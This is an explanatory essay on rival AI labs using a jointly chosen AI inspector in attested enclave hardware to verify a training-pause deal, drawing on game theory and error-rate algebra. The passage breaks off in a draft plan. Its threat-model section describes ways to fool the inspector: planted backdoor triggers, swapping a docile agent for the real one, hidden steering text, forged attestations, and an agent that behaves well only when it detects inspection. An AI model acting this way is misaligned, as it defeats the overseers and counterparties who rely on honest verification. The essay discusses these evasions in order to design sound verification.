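# Jointly Chosen AI Inspectors in Attested Hardware: How Rivals Could Verify a Bargain

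## Why rivals would agree on a single AI inspector

A joint AI inspector is an AI model that two rivals choose together to examine private material from both of them. The rivals agree in advance on the question it will answer, run it on hardware that proves which software ran, and release only a short verdict, usually pass or fail. The idea suits rivals who would both gain from a deal but cannot show each other the evidence that they are complying. It draws on arms control, cryptography and game theory, and several researchers published prototypes of its main parts in 2026.

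### The deal between Lab A and Lab B

Suppose two AI companies, Lab A and Lab B, agree not to start any training run above a set size for six months. A training run is the long computation that produces a new AI model, and its size here is the amount of arithmetic it takes. At each lab, an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, controls which runs start. Whether Lab A keeps the deal therefore depends on what its agent would do, so Lab B wants to know what that agent would do before holding back its own work.

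Both labs prefer a joint pause to a race. But each does best by running ahead while the other waits, and worst by waiting while the other runs ahead. So whatever Lab B does, Lab A gains by starting the big run, and the same is true for B. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause doesn't solve it, because a lab that plans to cheat would make the same promise. The labs might escape the dilemma if each could reliably learn how the other's agent behaves and make its own restraint conditional on what it learns.

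Real companies are close to this situation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the leading lab Anthropic, called on AI companies to coordinate on limiting the speed of AI progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, a direct competitor, replied that he agreed that pacing was needed (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Their agreement leaves open how either company would check on the other.

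Lab A has reason to withhold the evidence Lab B needs, which is the agent's weights and instructions. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets inside a model and that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with a copy can run the model and study it. The instructions tell the agent in plain language what to prioritise, so they amount to the lab's research plans. If Lab A shared both with Lab B, it would give away what it had paid to build, and Lab B could also search its copy for inputs that make the real agent misbehave.

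Scholars of arms control call this the transparency-security tradeoff. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes the term from Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control fails largely because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance can expose enough to endanger the monitored state. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the problem is worse when a technology's forbidden uses are hard to tell from its permitted ones, and when its owner has built it deeply into everything else. Training runs seem to meet both conditions, since the same cluster of chips does the large runs and the small ones, and the agent that schedules them is central to the lab's commercial work. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that controls on developing superintelligence could work without an optimal tradeoff. It says the ideal check would cost nothing and reveal only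 whether a party complies. A joint inspector is an attempt to approximate that check.

### Hashes, enclaves and attestation

The procedure relies on ordinary computer security tools, including the hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If Lab A gives Lab B the hash of its agent's weights today, B will notice if A submits different weights next week. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an inspection scheme built on such hash commitments, in which the verifier holds only signed hashes but can later demand that the other party open a random selection of the underlying files inside a secure environment.

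An enclave (also called a trusted execution environment, or TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that other software on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or alter its contents. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reports that the large cloud providers now offer enclaves that support the graphics chips AI models need, which makes it practical to run large models in them.

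An attestation is a statement that identifies the code in an enclave. It contains a measurement, which is a hash of the code and configuration at launch, and is signed with a key built into the hardware. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the recipient checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurement matches the approved software, and that the statement is not a replay of an old one. These checks do not show that the approved software is any good, because an enclave will run a biased inspector as correctly as a fair one.

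### The procedure from question to action

Put together for Labs A and B, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The labs agree on a question, for instance "Would this agent, with these instructions, start a training run above the limit during the next six months?" They write it into a signed plan, which also fixes the inputs, the steps and the permitted answers.
2. They pick a model to be the inspector. Both need to examine it beforehand, which favours a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and study them. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, point out that enclaves push in the same direction, since full attestation is impractical for a model whose weights the parties cannot see.
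3. They load the inspector in an enclave. Each lab requests an attestation and compares the measurement with the one in the plan. If the two differ, it sends nothing.
4. They submit their inputs. Each lab encrypts its agent's weights and instructions so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The inspector can then read the instructions, put the agent through mock requests for large runs and examine what it does.
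5. The enclave releases the verdict, one word about each agent. A simple fixed program stands between the inspector and the outside world and blocks everything except the permitted answers. With only "pass" and "fail" allowed, each verdict carries a single bit of information, however badly the inspector behaves.
6. The labs act on it. If both agents pass, both labs pause. If one fails, the plan or the deal must already say what follows, e.g. an appeal, a second run or the end of the agreement.

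Chips can prove which program produced a "fail", but they can't carry out the last step, because the labs themselves have to honour the consequences. The labs would also have to repeat the later steps whenever either agent changed, since a pass in January gives Lab B no assurance about an agent that Lab A retrains in March.

Working systems already follow much of this outline. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype in which an AI auditor in an enclave reads a private collection of files and can return only True, False, Unsure or Error. Rowstron offers it as an alternative to the choice auditors now face between full disclosure and claims that outsiders must take on trust. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino, 2025) brings together a company's model weights and an auditor's test code in an enclave, for cases where neither wants to show the other its material.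 The closest match to the case of A and B is *Auditor in a Box* (Rinberg, 2026), in which two parties who distrust each other sign a plan and then send encrypted data to an open model in an enclave.

If each lab brought its own inspector, Lab A would suspect B's inspector of failing A's agent unfairly, and Lab B would have no reason to believe A's inspector when it passed A's agent. With a single inspector, the labs argue about fairness once, before either knows the result, and both are held to the same standard. Lab A has less reason to ask for a lax inspector, since the same laxness could let B's agent through. The drawback is that a flaw known to only one lab can spoil the verdicts on both agents.

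### What older answers lack

Rivals could instead use a human third party as the inspector. Amodei's plan depends on "embedded evaluators", outsiders with employee-like access who check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to. Anthropic had begun working with some by November 2026, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By then, six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

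A human evaluator with broad access to a developer can notice something that nobody thought to ask about, while an inspector model answers only the question in the signed plan. But the human evaluator has more trouble convincing a rival. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap. He also accepted that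 the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

That seems a reasonable decision by Anthropic, but it leaves a competitor with little to rely on beyond METR's word. In the running example, Lab B would have to trust the evaluators' judgment and their independence from Lab A. Lab A would have to trust their discretion for years, because people remember what they have read, whereas an enclave can erase its memory after each run. Evaluators whom both sides trust may be even harder to find between hostile governments, which is the setting of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

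Cryptographers have an answer that requires no trusted party. In 1982 Andrew Yao posed the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to learn which of them is richer without revealing how much either has. His work began the field of secure multi-party computation, in which the parties exchange scrambled messages to jointly compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn only the result. In principle this works for any function a computer can evaluate. Nobody has to trust a chip maker, because the security rests on mathematics, sometimes with the added assumption that the participants do not collude.

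However, someone must first write the function down exactly. That is easy for "Is A's number larger than B's?" but hard for "Would this agent start a forbidden run?", because the answer depends on how a very large model reacts to situations that nobody has listed. The whole inspector could instead run under cryptographic protection, but Duddu and He cite reported times of hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one) for such methods. At 200 seconds per token, an inspector that wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning about a single agent would need about 23 days. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing anything else, are also hard to apply to loosely defined questions, as Rowstron notes.

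Shumailov and colleagues solve the millionaires' problem in a different way. The two people agree on a model, a prompt that asks which of two numbers is bigger, and rules that the inputs must be 32-bit integers and the output must be either "first" or "second". The model then acts as the trusted third party. Cryptography is a better choice for comparing two numbers, because it already does so with proofs. A model is useful for questions in ordinary language about messy material, which a formal protocol can't handle. The parties have to accept weaker guarantees, which Shumailov and colleagues call heuristic because they depend on how well the model and its environment behave.

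Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about decision theory, proposed something more drastic for AIs that want to cooperate, under the name "secure joint construction". Two AIs bargain until they agree on a procedure for making decisions. They then build a new AI that follows the procedure, and each watches the construction so that the other cannot slip anything in. Finally both transfer all their resources to the new AI and shut down. Couldn't one of them hold back at the last moment? Dai's reply was to program the successor so that if only one side transfers, it acts exactly as that side would have acted alone. Transferring then carries no risk, and the successor carries out the cooperative plan only when both have joined. (The idea is a relative of program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read one another before acting.)

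Dai openly assumed that the necessary construction technology would exist. Even with that technology, the remedy is out of proportion for Labs A and B, which want a six-month pause and would have to merge to get it. A joint inspector still lets both sides examine a shared machine before relying on it, but it doesn't require the transfer, so each lab keeps its own agent and computers.

*Agenda: Infrastructure for Trading with Partially Misaligned AIs* describes a milder, related proposal called the "negotiation box". Each side sends an AI delegate into a sealed environment, the delegates bargain with full knowledge of their principals' secrets, and only the conclusion comes out. The paper acknowledges that even the conclusion leaks something, since the terms hint at how badly each side needed a deal. Inspection leaks less, but if Lab A's agent fails, Lab B learns that A may have been preparing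 a large run, just as the deal is falling apart.

### What each side might try

Designers of these systems differ in how much bad behaviour they allow for. Duddu and He consider parties who follow the rules but try to infer more than they should, and parties who break the rules by sending malformed messages or hostile queries. But they trust the hardware manufacturer and set aside side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Rinberg assumes that each party would make the system depart from the plan if it could do so unnoticed, and that each can practise against its own copy of the open model for as long as it likes. Rinberg still trusts the enclave, and trusts the model to classify ordinary inputs faithfully. Shumailov and colleagues assume someone has already checked the model for backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only in response to a particular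 trigger.

Labs A and B can't take all of that for granted. Their deal has a harsher threat model, in which each lab wants to win, will cheat if it expects to escape detection, and has the money and skill to cheat well. An inspector can help only because a lab caught cheating loses at least the deal and probably its reputation.

When the labs choose an inspector, Lab A could press for one that it privately knows has a blind spot. If A helped train the model, it could have planted a backdoor, which it could then trigger by including a phrase in its own agent's instructions. It could also submit a docile agent for inspection and run the cluster with a different one, or hide text in the instructions that steers the inspector towards a pass. If the enclave is in A's building, A's engineers could attack the chip to read Lab B's weights or forge an attestation. Lab B has the same options wherever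 it has the same access.

The labs' motives also change with their roles. When Lab A is being inspected, it wants its agent to pass regardless of how the agent would actually behave. When Lab A is receiving the results, it wants the truth about B's agent and would also like to learn B's secrets. Lab A may eventually even want B's agent to fail when the agent should pass, because a false fail would let A leave the deal and blame B for the breach.

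## How accurate a verdict must be for a bargain to hold

Lab A will keep the deal if it gains more from honesty than from trying to slip a cheating agent past the inspector. That depends on how often the inspector is wrong and how much Lab A would gain by cheating successfully. Simple algebra gives the highest error rate at which the deal still holds. The algebra builds on a branch of game theory about players who can examine each other's decision procedures before they act.

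Suppose each lab gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

### Programs that read each other

A computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses this to change the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that chooses the move for them, and each program can read the other before choosing. One such program cooperates if the two files are identical and defects otherwise.

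If both labs hand in that program, the files match, so both labs hold back and get 3. If Lab A hands in anything else, the files no longer match, Lab B's program races, and Lab A gets at most 1. Neither lab can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is an equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. It makes cooperation stable even if the labs play only once.

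Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, of the kind game theorists call a folk theorem. Each player has a floor, which is the lowest payoff the others could force on it. If the players can reach an outcome by choosing their moves independently (at random, if they like), and it leaves everyone at or above their floor, then some program equilibrium produces it. Each lab's floor is 1, since a lab that races gets at least that much whatever its rival does. The identical-copy program is older than Tennenholtz's paper, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

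It is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if someone added a comment to one copy, without changing what it does, the other copy would defect against it. Labs A and B built their agents separately, so their files will never match.

Later researchers found more robust programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical logic to build programs that can cooperate with differently written opponents and never cooperate with one that defects. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposed a program that usually does whatever its opponent would do against it, but with a small probability cooperates without simulating the opponent, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and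 Conitzer favour this simulation approach because it treats programs that act alike the same way.

None of this transfers easily to neural networks. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that program equilibrium has stayed largely theoretical because a modern agent consists of millions of parameters that another agent can't interpret. They instead write each agent's policy as source code and have a language model read it, which worked in several simple coordination games and a small grid world. A joint inspector has a harder job because Lab A's agent is a set of weights and the inspector must not reveal to Lab B what it learns about them.

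### Commitments, mediators and secrets

Programs that read their opponents, price-matching adverts and legal contracts are all kinds of conditional commitment. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) covers them all in one model, in which each player picks a "commitment device" that selects that player's move in response to the other player's device.

One of their examples is a divorce. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer but is aggressive towards a tough one. Both spouses do best by hiring flexible lawyers, and they end up cooperating in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. This works only because each lawyer knows whether the other is tough or flexible.

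The theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers two players who know each other's payoffs. It allows every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem does, plus outcomes that depend on a shared random draw. For example, the labs might agree that only one may do a large run, and draw lots for it. Each submits a random number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point. If either lab picked its number at random, the other can't bias the result. In a game where two firms consider entering a market with room for one, drawing lots this way raises the best equal payoff from about 2.8 to 5. The theorem assumes that each device can see the other perfectly and actually makes the move.

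Game theorists have also studied mediators, trusted parties that players can ask to move on their behalf. A mediator follows rules that everyone knows in advance and has no power over players who decline its help. For Labs A and B, the rule could be to hold back for both labs if both sign up, and to race for a lab that signs up alone. Lab A then never does worse by signing up than by playing for itself, and if B signs up too, A gets 3 instead of at most 1. With more than two players, a mediator can also make many outcomes stable against groups that deviate together, which ordinary equilibria rarely are. But Lab A would have to let the mediator run its cluster. The labs can give an inspector less control than that, because it only gives an opinion.

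So far no player has had a secret worth protecting. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds secrets, and illustrates the difficulty with two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 offers to split some disputed territory without knowing whether Country 2's army is weak or strong. A strong Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but it keeps them out because they would also learn where its weak point is, and Country 1 could then attack it. If Country 1 thinks Country 2 is unlikely enough to be strong, it offers less than a strong Country 2 would accept, and they fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

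DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a device that discloses a player's secret only to a counterpart whose own device will disclose in return and carry out the agreed action. Their folk theorem shows that players with such devices can sustain every achievable outcome that leaves each player, given what it privately knows, at or above its floor, including the efficient ones, where no player could do better without another doing worse. The theorem assumes that disclosure is verifiable, so a weak army can't pass for a strong one. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and ability to commit that this requires.

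They also sketch how AI agents might do it, with copies of the agents reading each other's full code inside something like the negotiation box. The copies report back only what the devices allow, and if one tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents. This comes close to a joint inspector, but a copy of Lab A's agent that has read all of B's secrets has a motive to smuggle them out, so the box must catch every attempt. A joint inspector belongs to neither lab. In the war example, it could also report "strong" without revealing the location of the weak point, which removes Country 2's reason for refusing inspection.

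These results all assume that the programs, devices and lawyers have perfect information about what they are facing. An inspector replaces that with the assessment of one model, which is sometimes wrong. The results also assume that whatever the players show each other is what will really make the move, and an inspector does nothing to ensure this.

### A question with two right answers

Under the signed plan for Labs A and B, the inspector must judge whether each agent would start a run above the limit. For an honest agent, the answer depends on the inspector's verdicts. Lab B's agent has instructions to hold back if both agents pass and to race otherwise, since holding back against a cheat would be a mistake. If the inspector passes both agents, B's agent holds back, which makes its passing verdict correct. A failing verdict would also prove correct, because B's agent would then race. An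 inspector could therefore fail every honest agent it saw, and nobody could show that it had made an error.

Conditional promises often fail to determine a single outcome. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, imagine two people who each say "I go on vacation if you go." Both going and both staying home are consistent with what they said. If one of them instead wants to go only when the other stays home, no outcome is consistent. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two retailers who each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, which no pair of prices can satisfy.

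Logic settles the matter for programs that work by proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, given a large enough limit on the length of proofs, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem (1955), which says that a formal system that can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" can also prove the sentence. Take the sentence "this program cooperates with its copy." If a proof existed, the program would find it and cooperate, so the theorem's condition holds. An inspector model that reads instructions and tries out mock requests doesn't search for formal proofs, so the labs can't count on this result to make up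 for a badly worded question.

They can instead use the method of Kalai and colleagues, in which each player's device responds to the other player's device and never to its final move. The inspector then asks how the agent would respond to a verdict: "If both agents passed, would this agent start a run above the limit?" Lab B's honest agent would not, so it passes, while an agent that races regardless would, so it fails. A perverse agent that holds back only after a "fail" also fails, though either answer to the old question would have been wrong for it. In each case, the right answer no longer depends on which answer the inspector gives.

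During the mock requests, the inspector would tell the agent that both sides had passed. An agent that could distinguish this announcement from a real one could behave well during inspection and race afterwards.

### How many cheats the inspector may miss

An inspector's false-alarm rate, *a*, is the probability that it fails an agent that would keep the deal, and its miss rate, *b*, is the probability that it passes an agent that would break the deal. Suppose the deal takes effect only if both agents pass, and that otherwise both labs race and each get a payoff of 1.

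Take Lab A's decision first when Lab B is honest. If A is honest too, each agent passes with probability 1 − *a*, so both pass with probability (1 − *a*)². When they do, A gets 3 instead of 1. Its expected payoff is

1 + 2(1 − *a*)².

If A submits a cheating agent, that agent passes with probability *b* and B's passes with probability 1 − *a*. When both pass, A gets 5 instead of 1, so its expected payoff is

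1 + 4*b*(1 − *a*).

Honesty pays at least as well if the first amount is no smaller than the second. After cancelling the 1 and a factor of 1 − *a*, the condition is

*b* ≤ (1 − *a*)(3 − 1)/(5 − 1).

The 3 − 1 is a lab's gain from a working deal, and the 5 − 1 is its gain from a successful cheat. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the limit on *b* is 45%, so the inspector could miss nearly half of all cheats and a lab would still do better by being honest, because a lab caught cheating loses the deal.

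The required accuracy is surprisingly low because the payoffs are mild. If a lone cheat wins 100 instead of 5, the limit drops to about 1.8%.

| Payoff to a lone cheat | Highest miss rate at which honesty pays (*a* = 10%) | How many times likelier an honest agent must be to pass than a cheating one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 2 |
| 10 | 20% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 49.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 499.5 |

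Labs that think the winner of the race will take everything belong near the bottom of the table. The last column is the same condition rearranged, and is probably the easiest to remember. It also shows that an inspector with many false alarms can still satisfy the condition if it passes few enough cheats. An inspector that fails half of all honest agents but passes only 1% of cheats satisfies it even when a lone cheat wins 100, but two honest labs would then get their deal only a quarter of the time.

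An inspector at the other extreme can't distinguish the two kinds of agent and passes both equally often. In that case, no prisoner's dilemma satisfies the condition, because a lone cheat always gains more than a lab in a working deal. Duclaux and colleagues prove a similar result for programs that see only part of each other. If both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which here means both labs race. They note that tests on a fixed set of inputs leave a player free to cheat on every other input, unless its program can't distinguish the tests from the real interaction.

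For the same reason, *b* isn't a fixed property of the inspector. Lab A will disguise its cheating agent as well as it can, so *b* should be the miss rate for A's best disguise. If testers measure the miss rate on clumsy cheats, their figure will be too low. The rate must also cover the whole procedure. If the inspector had an independent 5% chance of missing a cheat on each attempt and a lab could try ten times, a cheat would get through about 40% of the time. Since one model inspects both agents, its errors may also be correlated. In that case, both rates should be the rates in runs where Lab B's agent passes, because Lab A's choice makes no difference in the others.

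A penalty for labs that fail inspection can make up for some misses, but the false-alarm rate limits how heavy it can be. If a lone cheat wins 100, a penalty of 10 raises the tolerable miss rate from 1.8% to about 11%. Honest labs would also pay it 10% of the time, because of false alarms. Once the penalty exceeds about 16, an honest lab does better by refusing inspection, and at that point the tolerable miss rate is still only about 15%.

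The condition no longer includes the victim's payoff of 0, but that payoff affects whether Lab B should join at all. Suppose *a* is 10%, *b* is 5%, and B thinks there is a 5% chance that A will cheat. B should then join unless falling behind a successful cheat would hurt it more than about 340 times as much as a working deal would help it. A commercial loss seems unlikely to be that large, but a government that feared for its survival might consider its loss that large.

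### What a pass or a fail tells the labs

How likely a verdict is to be true depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 5% of the agents in 2,000 inspections are cheats, and the inspector still fails 10% of honest agents and passes 5% of cheats. Then 190 of the 1,900 honest agents fail, as do 95 of the 100 cheats. Only a third of the 285 agents that fail are cheats.

A pass is much more informative than a fail. The inspector passes 1,710 honest agents and 5 cheats, so about 0.3% of passes are wrong. If Lab B publicly accused Lab A of cheating after every fail, it would be wrong two times out of three. The labs can therefore safely treat a pass as good evidence of honesty and a fail as a reason to investigate further.

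If the accuracy condition holds and both labs understand it, neither has a reason to cheat. Every fail would then be a false alarm, and the labs would know this when they ended the deal over one. They would still have to end it, because if fails had no consequences, the labs would have a reason to cheat again. With a 10% false-alarm rate, two honest labs lose their deal 19% of the time.

### Bargaining over a secret

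The labs might want to trade as well as restrain each other. Suppose Lab A has found a way to make models safer and Lab B would pay for it. B won't pay before seeing the method, and has no need to pay afterward. Economists call this a hold-up problem. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models a solution that uses AI agents in an enclave.

In their model, a seller has an invention worth ω, a number between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. A seller who keeps the invention can earn a fraction α₀ of its value. If nothing protects the invention, the buyer can take whatever the seller reveals, so the seller reveals nothing and earns α₀ω, and the buyer earns nothing.

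With an enclave, each side sends in an AI agent, and the buyer's agent also gets a budget. The seller's agent reveals the whole invention and the two negotiate a price. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise it deletes everything. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gains from trade equally. The seller first gets the α₀ω it could have earned alone, and then half of the remaining (1 − α₀)ω. Its share of the total value is therefore

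α₀ + (1 − α₀)/2 = (1 + α₀)/2.

A seller who could earn 20% of the value alone gets 60% of it in the deal, and the buyer gets 40%. As long as the secret isn't valuable enough for someone to break the hardware to get it, the only equilibrium is full disclosure at that price. Both sides are then better off than they would be without the enclave.

Stephenson and colleagues argue for showing a buyer's agent the whole product, rather than giving it a cryptographic proof of only the properties the buyer cares about, because an agent that has seen the product will know what else to ask. In their example, a buyer wants a forklift, the seller proves that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, and the buyer receives an elephant. This is also a reason to give a joint inspector full access to Lab A's agent and restrict only what leaves the inspection.

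The most useful part of the model for Labs A and B is how it handles pricing mistakes by the buyer's agent. If the agent offers too little, the seller's agent refuses and the buyer loses a deal but no money, while if it offers too much, the budget limits the buyer's loss. Stephenson and colleagues work through the case in which the seller's share is 60% and the errors are spread evenly around the right price. On a scale where the best possible invention is worth 1, a buyer without a budget cap stops gaining on average once errors can reach 0.4. With a cap, the buyer can tolerate errors of up to 0.6.

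These errors are random and average out to zero. A rival would try to cause errors in its own favour, for instance by describing the invention in a way that misleads the buyer's agent, and those errors could use up the buyer's margin much sooner. But the cap limits overpayment whatever its cause, because even a thoroughly deceived agent can't spend more than the buyer's budget.

A six-month pause has no such cap. If the inspector passes a cheating agent, Lab B could lose the whole six months. The labs could create a similar cap by agreeing to one month at a time and inspecting again before each renewal. A successful cheat would then win a month's lead, or less if the next inspection caught it. Shorter stages move the labs up the table, towards the rows where a mediocre inspector is good enough. More inspections also mean more false alarms, so the stages can't be too short.

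### Who carries out the deal, and which deal

The enclave in *NDAI* can complete a sale by itself because it holds both the invention and the payment, but it can't make Lab A pause. Tennenholtz noted that the computer running the players' programs need not have the authority to carry out the moves those programs select. A theorem need only assume that somebody has that authority.

This is a serious gap for the labs. Suppose both agents have passed and Lab B is holding back. Lab A still gets 5 by racing and 3 by keeping its word, as it did before the inspection. The verdict binds A only if the agent that passed is the one that controls the cluster, and A can't replace or bypass it. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this an obstacle to implementing their own scheme, since a player must show that the code it shared really governs its behaviour. If Lab A can swap agents undetected, *b* is effectively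 100% however good the inspector is. If the labs can't ensure that the inspected agent stays in control, they need an outside penalty, such as a court-enforced contract, that outweighs the extra 2 A would gain by cheating, or the extra 97 if a lone cheat wins 100.

The theory also leaves open which equilibrium the labs will reach, because mutual racing remains stable in all of these models. If Lab A expects Lab B to submit a cheat, A's best reply is to do the same. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations in which programs that score well become more common over time, and found that cooperation did better the more the programs could see of each other. (They regard this as a warning, because they are concerned with AI systems colluding against their overseers.) The result is encouraging for inspection, but two labs negotiating once are very different from a population of simple programs.

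Labs that want a deal have many to choose from. The folk theorems support every division of the gains that leaves both sides above their floor, including quite unfair ones. Kalai and colleagues concede that their construction needs substantial coordination to do better than the floor. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that agents may fail to cooperate when several efficient outcomes each look fair to someone.

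The choice affects how accurate the inspector has to be. Suppose Lab A negotiates a deal in which both labs hold back half the time and only B holds back the other half. On average A gets 4 and B gets 1.5, which is still more than the 1 each would get from racing, so the folk theorems allow the deal. But B now gains only 0.5 from honesty, while a successful cheat would give it 3 on average (5 when A holds back and 1 when A races). With a false-alarm rate of 10%, B stays honest only if the inspector misses no more than 22.5% of cheats, half of what the equal deal could tolerate. The limit for A rises to 67.5%, but a joint inspector has to meet the stricter limit for B, which has less to lose from being caught.

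## Writing the question, the permitted answers and the appeals

The accuracy limits for Labs A and B only make sense if both labs agree on what counts as a breach. Suppose Lab A thinks the deal lets its agent resume an old training run, and Lab B thinks it doesn't. An inspector that passes A's agent is right under A's reading and wrong under B's, and a better model wouldn't help. The labs have to settle the wording before anyone can measure a miss rate.

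### What the parties have to agree on

Shumailov and colleagues call their version of a joint inspector a Trusted Capable Model Environment. Like secure multi-party computation, it evaluates an agreed function of the parties' private data. Cryptographers write that function as a circuit, a network of simple logic operations. Shumailov and colleagues instead have a model compute it, well enough to satisfy the parties. The parties have to agree on the model, the prompt, the limits on inputs and outputs, and where information may flow.

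The environment must be stateless, so the model retains nothing from one run to the next. Otherwise Lab A's secrets could surface in a later run, or the model could treat a lab differently because of what it saw in an earlier one. The parties must also set in advance how information will flow, and be able to check that the right model, prompt and limits are in force. The model itself must be trustworthy and capable of the task. In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues considered these requirements only partly achievable. To illustrate the ideal, they imagine a chip with an open model built into it. The parties compare X-ray images of the chip with its blueprints, run it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and switch it off to clear its memory.

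A circuit needs less computation than a model only while the problem is small. In one example, two companies want to know how many age groups they both target. The circuit needs one operation per age group to detect a match and a few more to count the matches. It grows as the companies add finer groups and other attributes, while the computation needed to ask a model stays roughly constant.

A circuit also defines F exactly, which a prompt may not do. Shumailov and colleagues accept that nobody can fully prove a system that relies on a prompt correct, because ordinary language doesn't always specify one exact function. In another of their examples, a landlord and a business tenant use a model to check camera recordings, and it may answer YES only if the space is "severely damaged". The two could agree to that prompt and later disagree about whether a cracked window counts.

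They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a task with exact answers: checking whether a proposed three-colour scheme for a graph gave different colours to every pair of connected points. Across a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 points, the model was right 35% of the time. It approved only 14% of the correct schemes, and 83% of the schemes it approved were correct. These three figures imply that it approved about 8% of the incorrect schemes. A correct scheme was therefore less than twice as likely to pass as an incorrect one, but even the mildest version of the labs' dilemma requires a factor of two.

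Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old, small model, and current ones are much more capable. But Shumailov and colleagues also noticed that models wrote correct code for checking a scheme more often than they checked it correctly themselves. This suggests that Labs A and B should use ordinary programs for anything exact and the inspector for matters of judgement.

The prompt in this test numbered the colours from 1 to 3 but gave an example that used 0, 1 and 2. This mistake may not explain the poor score, but a model that took the range literally could have rejected every scheme that contained a 0. In a deal between rivals, unlike in this test, somebody would be trying to exploit such a mistake.

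### A plan that both sides sign

In *Auditor in a Box*, the signed plan is a graph of inputs, steps and outputs connected by arrows. Both parties sign the overall structure and every item in it. Each step is either a short program, which they sign word for word, or a call to a named open model with written rules that the step must satisfy.

In one example, an AI company wants to know how a customer uses its chatbot. The customer uploads a batch of her conversations, and the company may ask only what share of them are about work. The first step checks that the company's question is within the agreed scope, and if it isn't, nothing else runs. A model then sorts the conversations into "work" and "personal". Next, a fixed program looks for personal details and enforces a minimum group size of three, so that a count can't point to a single conversation. The company receives only the totals.

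A related workshop paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, applies the same protocol to safety monitoring. AI companies increasingly read conversations to look for misuse, and their customers have no technical way to check that the companies look for nothing else. The enclave never evaluates a question outside the signed scope, and any change of scope needs new signatures from both sides. Lab B therefore could not add a question about Lab A's research methods in the third month of a deal without Lab A's signature.

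The *Auditor in a Box* prototype runs its example plans from beginning to end in a real enclave. Outsiders can compare the enclave's measurement with the published software, and a log records signatures, verdicts and appeals without recording the data. The prototype also includes a tool that shows how different prompts affect the balance between false alarms and misses. Rinberg acknowledges that anyone can sign in as both parties and read each side's data, that a reboot may erase the plans, and that two ordinary users would find the interface difficult. The prototype is good evidence that the steps fit together, but nobody with a real interest in breaking its guarantees has tried to, so it provides almost no evidence of how the steps would hold up against Lab A's engineers.

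### A draft for Labs A and B

Suppose the labs set their limit at 10²⁶ operations, counting each addition or multiplication as one operation. A plan using the same kinds of steps might go as follows.

1. Each lab submits its agent's weights and instructions, along with the settings of the scheduler that assigns jobs to its chips. A program checks all of these against the hashes in the plan.
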